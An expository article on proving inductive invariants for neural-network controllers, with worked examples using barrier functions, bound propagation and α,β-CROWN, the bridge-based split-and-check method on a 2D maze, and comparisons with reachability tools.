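# Inductive invariants for neural network controllers: certifying and learning safe regions

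## What an inductive invariant is and what has to be proved

An inductive invariant is a set of states that a controlled system cannot leave once it is inside. If the set contains every possible starting state and no unsafe state, the system always stays safe. Computer scientists use such sets to prove that a program never reaches a bad state, however often its loops run. Control theorists have long studied the same kind of set for differential equations, usually under the name "positively invariant set". *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) treats the two notions as analogues.

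Inductive invariants have become more important now that neural networks act as controllers, because nobody can tell by inspection what a trained network will do in every situation. Classical methods for finding invariant sets are of limited help because they assume linear, polynomial or otherwise tractable equations, which a network does not have. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes an authority that must decide whether to certify a vendor's controller. A proven invariant would show that the controller is safe from every starting state inside it, even if nobody can interpret the network.

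### Plant, policy and closed loop

The plant is the system being controlled, such as a pendulum, a spacecraft or a car. Its state x is a list of numbers, typically positions and velocities. The policy π, also called the controller, maps the state to an action u = π(x). In discrete time the plant follows a rule x' = f(x, u), where x' is the state one step later. Substituting the policy into this rule gives the closed loop x' = F(x), where F(x) = f(x, π(x)), so each state determines all later states.

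The unsafe set holds the states that violate the safety requirement, such as those in which the car touches a wall. The safe set holds all other states. Whether a state is in the safe set depends only on that state, not on the states that follow. A car one metre from a wall and driving towards it at 100 kilometres an hour is therefore in the safe set, even though it can't brake in time to avoid hitting the wall.

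### The three conditions

A set I proves the closed loop safe if it meets three conditions:

1. I contains every starting state.
2. Every closed-loop step from a state in I ends in I, so that F(x) is in I whenever x is.
3. I contains no unsafe state.

Safety follows by induction. The system starts in I because I contains all the starting states. If it is in I at step t, it is also in I at step t + 1, because no step leads out of I. It is therefore in I at every step, and since I contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

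Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, write the same conditions as logical implications and call closure under the step "inductiveness". This condition is usually the hardest of the three to check because it is the only one that involves the network. Their version also covers plants with several possible next states, such as when wind may or may not blow, in which case every possible next state must lie in I.

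An inductive invariant reduces a proof about infinitely many steps to a proof about one step, but that proof must hold for every state in I. The main alternative is to follow the system forward from its starting states. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, builds a fixed number of steps T into its definition of a neural feedback system, and a proof over T steps does not cover step T + 1. A larger T still leaves later steps unproved. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug dosing, the approximation errors of such methods also compound from step to step, which prevents them from giving guarantees for unlimited time.

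In principle, the invariant method can prove any safe system safe, because the set of all states the system ever visits is itself an inductive invariant. That set may be impossible to write down, however, so most of the work is finding a simpler invariant that still proves safety.

### An example by hand

Take a plant with a single number as its state, x' = 1.5x + u. Without control the state grows by half at every step. The policy is a network with two ReLU units, where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

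u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

Working through the cases shows that u equals −x between −1 and 1, stays at 1 below that range and stays at −1 above it. The closed loop is then

- F(x) = 1.5x + 1 for x ≤ −1,
- F(x) = 0.5x for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- F(x) = 1.5x − 1 for x ≥ 1.

The system starts somewhere with |x| ≤ 1.5, and states with |x| above 3 are unsafe.

The safe set itself, [−3, 3], is not an inductive invariant. It contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones, but it is not closed under the step: 2.5 goes to 2.75, which goes to 3.125. The system never reaches 2.5, however. From 1.5 it moves to 1.25, then to 0.875, and then halves at every step. Computer scientists often use "invariant" for any property that holds in all the states a system reaches, and in that loose sense |x| ≤ 3 is an invariant here. A failed check of inductiveness therefore does not show that a system is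 unsafe. The candidate set may just be too large, and the usual remedy is to try a smaller one.

The interval [−2, 2] is such a set. F is increasing, so its values on the interval lie between F(−2) = −2 and F(2) = 2, and no step leaves the interval. The interval also contains the starting states and no unsafe state, which completes the proof.

It is also the largest invariant inside the safe set. For any x above 2, x' − 2 = 1.5(x − 2), so the distance past 2 grows by half at each step until the state passes 3. By symmetry, the same happens below −2. An invariant inside the safe set cannot contain any state from which the system eventually leaves the safe set.

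The example also shows why checking the network alone is not enough. This policy never pushes the state away from zero and never pushes harder than 1. A tool could prove both facts for every x without knowing the plant. But they don't ensure that a system at 2.5 stays safe, because the push there is in the right direction but too weak.

### Continuous time and Nagumo's condition

Many plants obey a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), instead of moving in steps. A continuous trajectory cannot jump, so it can leave a closed set only by crossing the boundary, and it is enough to look there. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the condition in 1942. As Ghorbal and Sogokon put it informally, a closed set is invariant exactly when, at each point of its boundary, the vector field f points into the set or along its edge. If the set consists of the states with g(x) ≤ 0, for a smooth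 function g whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the condition reads

∇g(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 wherever g(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which g changes along the trajectory.

A similar system in continuous time is dx/dt = 0.5x + u with the same policy. The velocity is 1 − 1 = 0 at x = 2 and also 0 at x = −2, so [−2, 2] passes the boundary check. At x = 2.5 the velocity is 0.25, which points outward. In discrete time, checking only the boundary would not be enough, because a single step can go from deep inside a set to outside it.

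Nagumo's basic theorem, translated from German in Menner and Lavretsky's *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024), guarantees only that some solution from each point stays in the set. Where an equation has several solutions, others may leave. For example, the half-line x ≤ 0 satisfies Nagumo's condition under dx/dt = 2√|x| because the velocity at 0 is zero, but a system starting at 0 can either stay there or leave the set along x = t². Nagumo proved that every solution stays in the set if there is also a bound on how fast f varies from point to point. Closed loops with ReLU networks satisfy this requirement on any bounded region if the plant's own equations are smooth. Nagumo also proved that a strict inequality on the boundary is enough without the bound.

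Without the requirement on the gradient, the test can pass wrongly. For example, the half-line x ≤ 0 can also be described by x³ ≤ 0. Under dx/dt = 1, a system starting at x = 0 leaves this set immediately, but the test passes because the rate of change of x³ is 3x², which is zero at the boundary. Ghorbal and Sogokon urge similar care with sets that have corners because they combine several inequalities. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (2022) derives exact conditions for polyhedra, ellipsoids and cones.

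Finally, the condition can hold with no margin. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) gives an example of an invariant set that loses its invariance under an arbitrarily small disturbance. The interval [−2, 2], the largest invariant in the discrete example, has the same weakness. The state 2 maps to itself, but an upward disturbance of 0.01 starts it moving toward 3. The smaller interval [−1.5, 1.5] maps into [−1.25, 1.25], so it remains invariant under any disturbance of up to 0.25 per step.

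### Reachable, invariant and controlled invariant sets

The reachable set is the set of all states that the closed loop visits from some starting state. In the example it is [−1.5, 1.5], because the first step maps that interval into itself. It is the smallest inductive invariant that can serve as a safety proof, because any other such invariant must contain it.

An invariant set is any set the closed loop never leaves. Every interval [−c, c] with c between 0 and 2 is invariant, and any of those with c of at least 1.5 is enough to prove safety. The safe set always contains a largest invariant set, because a union of invariant sets is invariant.

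A controlled invariant set depends on the plant and its actuators but not on the policy in use. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines it as a set S in which every state x has some admissible action u with f(x, u) in S. Equivalently, S lies inside Pre(S), the set of states from which some action leads into S in one step. If the actuator in the example could deliver any push up to 1.5, the action u = −0.5x would hold the state where it is, so the whole safe set [−3, 3] would be controlled invariant. Starting from 2.5, the network would still let the state leave the safe set, because it never pushes harder than 1. A controlled invariant set therefore shows that some policy could keep the state in the set, but doesn't prove that the installed policy will. Designers use these sets to build filters that override dangerous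 actions.

If the actuator itself is limited to 1, however, the largest controlled invariant set shrinks to [−2, 2], because from any state above 2, even the strongest input leaves the next state further from zero. No other policy could then do better than the network.

### Boxes, polytopes and level sets

A computer can check only sets with a finite description. The simplest is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. To prove that a box is invariant, one treats the closed loop as a single function from the current state to the next and shows that it maps every state in the box to a state in the box. A polytope is the set of states that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, Cx ≤ d, so its sides can be slanted.

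Song and colleagues consider it unlikely that a highly nonlinear system has a box-shaped invariant, and boxes can fail even for stable linear systems. One example is a closed loop in the plane that rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin and shrinks it by a tenth at each step. Every trajectory spirals in to the origin, but the corner (1, 1) of the square with sides at ±1 moves to about (0, 1.27), which is outside the square. No other box centred on the origin is invariant either. A regular octagon or a disc centred on the origin is invariant, because the rotation maps it onto itself and the shrinking moves it inward.

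The disc is a level set, meaning the set of states where some function is at most a constant. Lyapunov functions are one source of such sets. A Lyapunov function V is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along trajectories. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) likens it to a store of energy. If V does not rise in any step from the set {V ≤ c}, then V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c for every x in the set, so the set is invariant.

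For the one-dimensional example, we can use V = x². When |x| is at most 1, a step reduces V to a quarter of its value. When |x| is between 1 and 2, the new value is (1.5|x| − 1)², which is smaller than x². V stays the same at |x| = 2 and increases beyond that. The level set {V ≤ c} is therefore invariant for every c up to 4, and it contains the starting states if c is at least 2.25. Any c from 2.25 to 4 thus gives a proof, and c = 4 again gives [−2, 2]. Choosing c = 9 would cover the whole safe set, but that level set is not invariant. Starting from x = 2.5, for example, V goes from 6.25 to 7.56 and then to 9.77, which exceeds 9. The function also yields the region of attraction, the states from which the system converges to the equilibrium at 0. This region is |x| < 2, which excludes the endpoints because a system at exactly 2 stays there, safe but not converging to 0.

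A barrier function is a function B that is at most 0 on the starting states, above 0 on the unsafe states, and unable to rise past 0 along a trajectory. It does not require trajectories to converge. In the example, B = x² − 4 is a barrier function. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the method for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) stresses that the method does not require computing the reachable set. Many papers reverse the sign and put the safe side at B ≥ 0, but the method is otherwise the same.

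Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give a two-dimensional case that one can still check by hand. The plant is

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀,
dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁,

with each action limited to [−1, 1]. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A large language model proposed the policy u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and, with the sign turned round, the barrier function B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The set {B ≤ 0} is the unit disc, which plainly contains the starting states and misses the unsafe ones, and the actions stay within their limits. There remains Nagumo's condition on the unit circle. Differentiating B along the closed loop gives

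−dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂², with q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁².

On the circle the first two terms add up to at least 1, the product q·x₁x₂ is at least −0.7, and the cosine term is never negative. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary, so the disc is invariant.

### Proposing and proving

The correctness of the proof does not depend on where the barrier function came from. A language model, a trained network, an engineer's guess or chance may supply the candidate, as long as someone then proves that it meets the three conditions. If it does not meet them, the check fails and only time is lost. Work on neural controllers therefore uses a learner, which can be fast and unreliable, to propose candidates, and a sound verifier that accepts only what it can prove. Trust then rests on the verifier and on the model of the plant, since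 a proof about f holds for the real machine only as far as f describes it.

Learned candidates have to be checked because they may be invalid. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The family of networks may contain no valid function, or the training loss, which penalises violations only at a finite number of sampled states, may fail to enforce the conditions between those states.

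Simulation has the same gap. Suppose the starting states in the one-dimensional example extended to |x| ≤ 2.001. About one start in 2,000 would lead to an unsafe state, and a thousand random simulations would have about a 60% chance of missing all of them. Even a simulation started at 2.001 would miss the failure if it ran for fewer than 18 steps, because the state doesn't leave the safe set until the 18th. Cao and colleagues use sampled states to reject bad candidates quickly, but they say that passing this screen "provides no guarantee".

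Counterexample-guided training uses failed checks to improve the candidate. The learner fits a candidate to a set of sample states, and the verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the learner trains again, until the verifier proves that no violation exists. Abate traces the scheme to the automatic synthesis of computer programs. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) shows a small run in which two candidates fail, each on one new counterexample, and the third passes. However, *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) notes that the loop may never end. In the one-dimensional example, this happens if the learner starts from |x| ≤ 3 and after each round removes exactly the states whose next step leaves the interval. The limits 3, 2.67, 2.44, 2.30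 and so on approach 2 without reaching it, and none of these intervals is invariant. A learner that removes slightly more each time finishes in a few rounds.

Verifiers come in several kinds. An SMT solver decides whether any numbers satisfy the formula "some state in the set has its next state outside"; if none do, the set is closed under the step. Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a region, and branch and bound splits the region wherever those limits are too loose to decide whether the property holds. Sum-of-squares programming, which suits polynomial systems, proves an inequality by rewriting an expression as a sum of squares. A proof assistant such as Lean uses a small trusted program to check a written proof line by line.

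These tools differ in speed and in what they can prove. In the unit-disc example, SMT solvers settled everything except Nagumo's condition, which they could not prove within the 30-second limit because of the cosine. Lean accepted a proof of it at the third attempt. Cao and colleagues' system solved 81 of 105 problems. SMT solvers alone could verify 59 of the 81 final candidates, and Lean alone could verify 64. The solvers typically took seconds, while Lean took minutes.

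Some tools prove a weaker statement than the exact conditions. They leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where V and its rate of decrease both approach zero, or they accept an answer that holds only up to a numerical tolerance. When Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on 51 problems, the methods verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those passed a check against the exact conditions. A verifier that runs out of time has neither proved nor refuted its candidate. The set may still be an invariant, but proving it may take a better verifier or a simpler description of the set.

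## A two-dimensional maze: proving that a box is invariant

To prove that a box is invariant, a verifier needs guaranteed bounds on where one step can lead from any point inside it. When the system includes a neural network, verifiers usually compute these bounds by bound propagation. The calculation can be done by hand for the one-dimensional system with the invariant [−2, 2], and it also applies to a two-dimensional maze with networks of up to 2,048 neurons.

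### Bound propagation

Written as one function, the closed loop is

x' = 1.5x + 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1),

and the verifier has to show that x' lies in [−2, 2] for every x in [−2, 2].

The crudest method passes intervals through the formula. If x lies in [−2, 2], then 1.5x lies in [−3, 3], ReLU(x + 1) in [0, 3] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1]. Adding up the extremes gives x' ≤ 3 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 5 and x' ≥ −3 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −5. These limits are correct but far too wide, because the method treats the terms as independent when they all depend on the same x. For example, the 5 combines 1.5x = 3, which happens only at x = 2, with ReLU(x + 1) = 0, which happens only at x ≤ −1.

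Linear bounds keep x in the formula. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used verifier, replace each ReLU by two straight lines. If its input z can be anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. ReLU(z) is z if z cannot be negative and 0 if z cannot be positive, so in those cases the replacement is exact.

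In the example, x + 1 ranges over [−1, 3] and x − 1 over [−3, 1], which gives

- α₁(x + 1) ≤ ReLU(x + 1) ≤ 0.75x + 1.5,
- α₂(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.25x + 0.5.

For an upper bound on x', we need the lower line for ReLU(x + 1), because that term has a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(x − 1):

x' ≤ 1.5x + 1 − α₁(x + 1) + 0.25x + 0.5 = (1.75 − α₁)x + 1.5 − α₁.

The right side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 5 − 3α₁. A slope of 0 therefore gives x' ≤ 5, no better than plain intervals, while a slope of 1 gives exactly x' ≤ 2. For the lower bound the lines change places:

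x' ≥ 1.5x + 1 − (0.75x + 1.5) + α₂(x − 1) = (0.75 + α₂)x − 0.5 − α₂.

This is smallest at x = −2, where it equals −2 − 3α₂. The slope α₂ = 0 gives the exact bound of −2, and α₂ = 1 gives −5. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the calculation proves that [−2, 2] is invariant.

The two ReLUs need different slopes, so no single default would have worked. Verifiers search for good slopes by gradient descent, as in training a network. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can loosen the bound but cannot make the proof wrong.

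In a deeper network the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer it replaces the ReLUs by their upper or lower lines, depending on the signs of their coefficients, until only the input is left. This requires a range for the input of every ReLU, which comes from running the same procedure on the part of the network before that ReLU. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

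### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part. Suppose it had chosen the worst slopes above and obtained only [−5, 5]. It can split [−2, 2] at 0. On [0, 2], x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The input of the other ReLU now ranges over [−1, 1], so its upper line is x/2. Hence

x' ≤ 1.5x + 1 − (x + 1) + 0.5x = x ≤ 2,

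and x' is at least −1 whatever the remaining slope. The half [−2, 0] is the mirror image. One split has made the choice of slopes irrelevant, partly because lines fit a curve better over a shorter range and partly because fewer ReLUs can change sign there.

Plain intervals cannot prove that [−2, 2] is invariant, however finely the region is split. On the piece from 2 − w to 2, they give the bound x' ≤ 2 + w, which exceeds 2 for every positive width w. They fail because [−2, 2] has no margin. The smaller invariant [−1.5, 1.5] has a margin, and twelve pieces of width 0.25 are enough to prove it even with plain intervals. A margin therefore makes an invariant easier to prove as well as more robust.

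A verifier can also split on the sign of one ReLU's input. Take the case x + 1 ≤ 0, in which ReLU(x + 1) is 0 and the upper bound becomes 1.75x + 1.5. Maximising this over [−2, 2] still gives 5, because the expression does not contain the new assumption that x ≤ −1. As *Closing the Loop* explains, the β in the name α,β-CROWN stands for a multiplier that brings the assumption in. Subtracting β(x + 1), with β ≥ 0, can only raise the bound where x ≤ −1, so the bound stays valid:

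x' ≤ 1.75x + 1.5 − β(x + 1).

With β = 1.75 the x cancels and the bound drops from 5 to −0.25.

Control problems often have few state variables, and Li and colleagues mostly split the region of states. The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. A better one multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halves the side with the largest product, since that variable contributes most to the spread. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches for violating states before and during splitting. It stops when it has proved every piece, found a violation or run out of time.

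### The maze and its candidate

Zhou and Tripakis applied these tools to a navigation problem that they call a 2D maze, although its safe region is a plain rectangle. The state (x, y) is the position of an object, and the network outputs a horizontal and a vertical push, a and b. The plant is

x' = x + 0.1a, y' = y + 0.1b.

The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. It should move to the square where both coordinates lie between 0.8 and 0.9, and it must keep x between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98.

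The candidate is the box [0.25, 0.95] × [0.55, 0.95]. It contains the starting region and lies inside the safe one, so two of the three conditions hold at a glance. The remaining condition is that no step leaves the box. For x this means 0.25 ≤ x + 0.1a ≤ 0.95, and solving for the network's outputs gives

- 2.5 − 10x ≤ a ≤ 9.5 − 10x,
- 5.5 − 10y ≤ b ≤ 9.5 − 10y.

At the centre of the box, (0.6, 0.75), a can be anything between −3.5 and 3.5, and b anything between −2 and 2. At the right edge, x = 0.95, the network must not push right. If its outputs stay between −1 and 1, the limits matter only within 0.1 of an edge. But the target square comes within 0.05 of the right and top edges, so a network trained to go there has to push less towards those edges in the strip where a small error would break the invariant.

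An object can stay in the box without ever reaching the target. For example, a network that always outputs zero would leave the object where it started and pass the check.

### Splitting the proof with a bridge

The direct approach, which Zhou and Tripakis call the monolithic method, is to give an SMT solver one formula that describes the network, the plant and the box. Each ReLU in the network has two cases, depending on whether its input is negative. The smallest network in their tests has two layers of 32 neurons, which allows 2⁶⁴ combinations of cases. The solver can rule out many of these together, but the work still grows steeply with the size of the network.

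The specialised network verifiers of the time could handle large networks, but they accepted only conditions that limit the inputs and the outputs separately. The requirement a ≤ 9.5 − 10x relates an output to an input, and Zhou and Tripakis found no way to state it in the tools they tried.

Their solution is an intermediate condition on states and actions, which they call a bridge. It replaces the single formula with two:

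1. For every state in the box, that state and the network's action there satisfy the bridge.
2. Whenever a state and an action satisfy the bridge, the plant's next state lies in the box.

Only the first formula involves the network, and only the second involves the plant. If both hold, no step leaves the box. Conversely, if the box is invariant, a working bridge always exists, namely the exact statement "the state is in the box and the action is the network's output". But with that bridge, the second formula is the original one again, so nothing is gained. A useful bridge has to be much simpler than the network and still strict enough to guarantee that the next state stays in the box.

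A bridge that describes only the actions, as a range that the network's outputs never leave, can fail. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a small counter that starts at 0 and should run 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. At each step a network reads the count s and outputs a number a. If a is negative, the counter goes up by one, and otherwise it returns to 0. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3, so the set 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is invariant. The strictest true statement about the actions alone on that set is "a is −1 or 1". This allows the action −1 at s = 3, which would take the counter to 4, so the second formula fails. The bridge "s is between 0 and 2 and a is −1, or s is 3 and a is 1" succeeds because it mentions the state and so rules out that action at s = 3.

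An action-only bridge would not work in the maze. The push a must not be positive at the right edge of the box and must not be negative at the left edge, so a range of pushes that is acceptable at both edges can contain only zero.

### The split-and-check algorithm

Zhou and Tripakis build the bridge automatically from pieces of the box. Each piece p has a range ψ that is guaranteed to contain the network's outputs for all states in p. The complete bridge is "the state is in p₁ and the action in ψ₁, or the state is in p₂ and the action in ψ₂", and so on. Since the pieces cover the box and each range contains the network's outputs for its piece, the first formula must hold. Only the second still has to be checked, and this can be done separately for each piece.

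The algorithm starts with the whole box as its only piece and repeats four steps:

1. Take a piece p and compute a guaranteed output range ψ by bound propagation.
2. Ask an SMT solver whether every state in p, combined with every action in ψ, leads into the box. If so, add p and ψ to the bridge.
3. Otherwise, ask whether every such combination leads out of the box. If so, stop: the candidate is not invariant.
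4. If neither holds, halve p along each dimension and put the parts back in the queue.

When the queue is empty, the box is invariant.

Suppose a piece covers x from 0.775 to 0.95 and bound propagation gives a range of −0.4 to 0.3 for a. In the worst case x' is 0.95 + 0.03 = 0.98, which is outside the box, but most combinations of x and a stay inside, so the algorithm splits the piece at 0.8625. On the right half the bounds on a might tighten to between −0.4 and −0.1, so x' is at most 0.94. On the left half a may still reach 0.3, but x' is then at most 0.8925, so both halves pass. The larger piece failed because its check combined the largest x with a value of a that the network outputs only at smaller x.

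Step 3 is needed because loose bounds alone can make step 2 fail. If every combination leads outside, loose bounds cannot be the cause, since the network's real action is one of those in ψ. For example, if x runs from 0.94 to 0.95 and a from 0.2 to 0.3, the next x is at least 0.96, so every state in the piece leaves the box. Without step 3, the algorithm would keep splitting forever when no bridge exists.

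Even with the test, the algorithm may never finish, because a box with no margin can leave some piece undecided no matter how small the pieces become. The algorithm finished in all the experiments that Zhou and Tripakis report.

### Results for nine networks

The researchers trained nine two-layer networks and tested the same box on all of them. They used the SMT solver Z3 and computed the output ranges with AutoLiRPA, the library at the core of α,β-CROWN. The table gives times in seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. A dash means the one-formula check had not finished after an hour.

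| Neurons | One formula | Split check | Splits | One formula, noisy maze | Split check, noisy maze | Splits, noisy maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 12 | 39.73 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 2 × 40 | 113.69 | 0.70 | 13 | 296.61 | 0.66 | 13 |
| 2 × 48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 10 | 3,002.20 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | 8 | – | 0.46 | 9 |
| 2 × 64 | – | 0.76 | 15 | – | 0.61 | 12 |
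| 2 × 128 | – | 2.21 (disproved) | 64 | – | 1.43 | 28 |
| 2 × 256 | – | 1.68 | 27 | – | 1.18 | 23 |
| 2 × 512 | – | 3.04 | 60 | – | 2.30 | 45 |
| 2 × 1024 | – | 1.94 | 38 | – | 5.23 | 102 |

In the ordinary maze, going from 32 to 56 neurons per layer makes the one-formula check 23 times slower. The time for the split check follows the number of splits much more closely than the size of the network. The largest network, with 2,048 neurons, needed 38 splits and took less time than the one half its size, which needed 60. Each split produces four new pieces, so 38 splits give only 153 pieces, counting the original box. The number of splits depends mostly on how closely the network's actions approach their limits near the edges, and how tightly the bounds follow the actions there.

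After examining 160 pieces for the 2 × 128 network, the algorithm found one from which every state leaves the box. The box is therefore not invariant for that network, but another box might still give a proof.

The algorithm does not search for a candidate invariant. Zhou and Tripakis supplied one by hand, the same for every network, and their talk slides list finding candidates automatically as future work. In this maze the search would be small. A box has four edges, and since it must contain the starting region and stay inside the safe region, its left edge must lie between 0.22 and 0.3 and its bottom edge between 0.54 and 0.6. With more dimensions, or with sets that are not boxes, guessing a candidate becomes harder than checking it.

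The noisy maze has the plant x' = x + 0.1ca, y' = y + 0.1cb, where c can be any number between 0.5 and 1. The second formula has to hold for every such c, which adds one variable to the solver's query but doesn't change the part that encodes the network. The researchers retrained all nine networks for this plant, and the algorithm proved the box invariant for each of them.

This version shows that the method can handle uncertainty in the plant, but it is a mild test of robustness because the noise can only weaken a push. If the object starts in the box and the full push would leave it in the box, any weaker push moves it to a point on the straight line between those two positions, which is also in the box. Any network that passes the ordinary check therefore passes the noisy one. A gust that could move the object by 0.01 in any direction would be a harder test, because the network would have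 to push back with a strength of at least 0.1 at every edge.

### Following the reachable set instead

Most verification tools for neural controllers follow the reachable set for a fixed number of steps instead of using invariants, so they don't need a candidate invariant. At each step, they compute a set that contains every possible next state and check that this set contains no unsafe states.

The errors compound because each computed set is somewhat too large and becomes the starting point for the next. The linear system from the previous section that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth is an extreme case. If a tool encloses the rotated square in an upright box at every step, each box is 1.27 times as wide as the last. After 50 steps the box is about 170,000 times as wide as at the start, although the real states have shrunk to about half a percent of their original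 distance from the origin. An invariance check covers a single step, so its errors cannot build up this way, and splitting can reduce them.

Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the ordinary maze for 50 steps, with a continuous-time version of the plant for JuliaReach, which required one. Both tools finished within seconds on every network, but NNV could not prove safety for the 2 × 40 or 2 × 512 networks, and JuliaReach could not prove it for the 2 × 512 or 2 × 1024 networks. The invariant proves that all three networks keep the object safe forever, so these were false alarms.

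The reachability tools did better on one network. The researchers write that their method verified safety in all the scenarios, but for the 2 × 128 network it only disproved the candidate. Both reachability tools handled that network without trouble, so it is safe for at least 50 steps. A reachability tool can succeed where an invariance check fails because it does not have to account for states that the system never reaches.

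If a computed set ever falls inside an earlier one, all later states stay within the sets already computed. The union of those sets is then an inductive invariant, so the proof holds for all time. Over-approximation often prevents this containment, even when the real states settle down.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how reachability tools perform on a wider range of systems. In an annual friendly competition, four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. Every benchmark has a fixed time window, from under a second for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for a docking spacecraft. In the cruise control benchmark, the tools check whether a car keeps its distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes.

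CORA verified a quadrotor with 12 state variables over one of these windows in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach first had to divide the starting region into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each of its six dimensions. The tools also disproved some properties by following a single trajectory into an unsafe state. Such a result is stronger than a failed invariance check because it shows that the system itself is unsafe.

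Long time windows and frequent control steps remain difficult. In one benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart and updates its action every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. Only CORA solved it, after cutting each side of the starting region to 40% of its length. No tool solved the full docking problem, and CORA's computed set "explodes over time" even though simulations look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the docking benchmark's nonlinear speed limit. The list of solved and unsolved instances was essentially the same as in 2025.

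How a network was trained can affect verification as much as the choice of tool. One navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. The quadrotor section also covers this kind of training, which uses the verifier's own bounds.

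The verification result can also depend on how the control loop is modeled. Three tools verified a single pendulum whose network updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it between updates. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and it found a violation under that model.

Newer reachability methods reduce the build-up of errors. The CLIPPER algorithm in *Closing the Loop* combines the plant and the network over all T steps into one calculation, so the bounds on later states still depend on the initial state. It can split the ranges of intermediate states as well as the starting region. With the total number of pieces held fixed, splitting intermediate ranges made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume on two benchmarks. On discrete-time versions of the 2025 competition problems, CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 instances and CORA handled eight, but CLIPPER's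 bounds still cover only the first T steps.

### Plant and policy in one calculation

Before publishing their method in 2024, Zhou and Tripakis also tried to do without a bridge by building the plant into the network. This failed because the verifiers did not support the necessary operations. Even adding the network's input to its output, which the maze requires, was a problem. A network verifier also works only when each input has one output, which ruled out the noisy maze.

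Current verifiers have largely removed these limits. α,β-CROWN now accepts any function built from a list of basic operations, including multiplication, division, sines, square roots and the usual parts of a network. Li and colleagues' first example is a system of the form x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN is a network, and the maze has the same form. A user can give the verifier the whole closed loop as one function, with the candidate box as both the input region and the required output range. Song and colleagues prove their boxes invariant in this way.

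Uncertainty in the plant no longer requires an SMT solver either, if bounded numbers can describe it. Li and colleagues treat each disturbance as an extra input with its own range. In the noisy maze, c would be a third input between 0.5 and 1. The product of c and the network's output is not linear, but the verifier can bound it between planes, just as it bounds a ReLU between lines.

Treating the loop as a whole also gives tighter bounds, as the one-dimensional example shows. Over [−2, 2] the network's output u lies in [−1, 1]. A bridge that records only these two ranges allows x = 2 together with u = 1, which gives x' = 4. Halving the interval gives [0, 2], where u lies in [−1, 0], and the bridge still allows x' = 3. Halving again gives [1, 2], where u is always −1 and the bound falls to 2. The bridge method therefore needs three splits to prove an invariant that linear bounds on the whole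 loop can prove without splitting.

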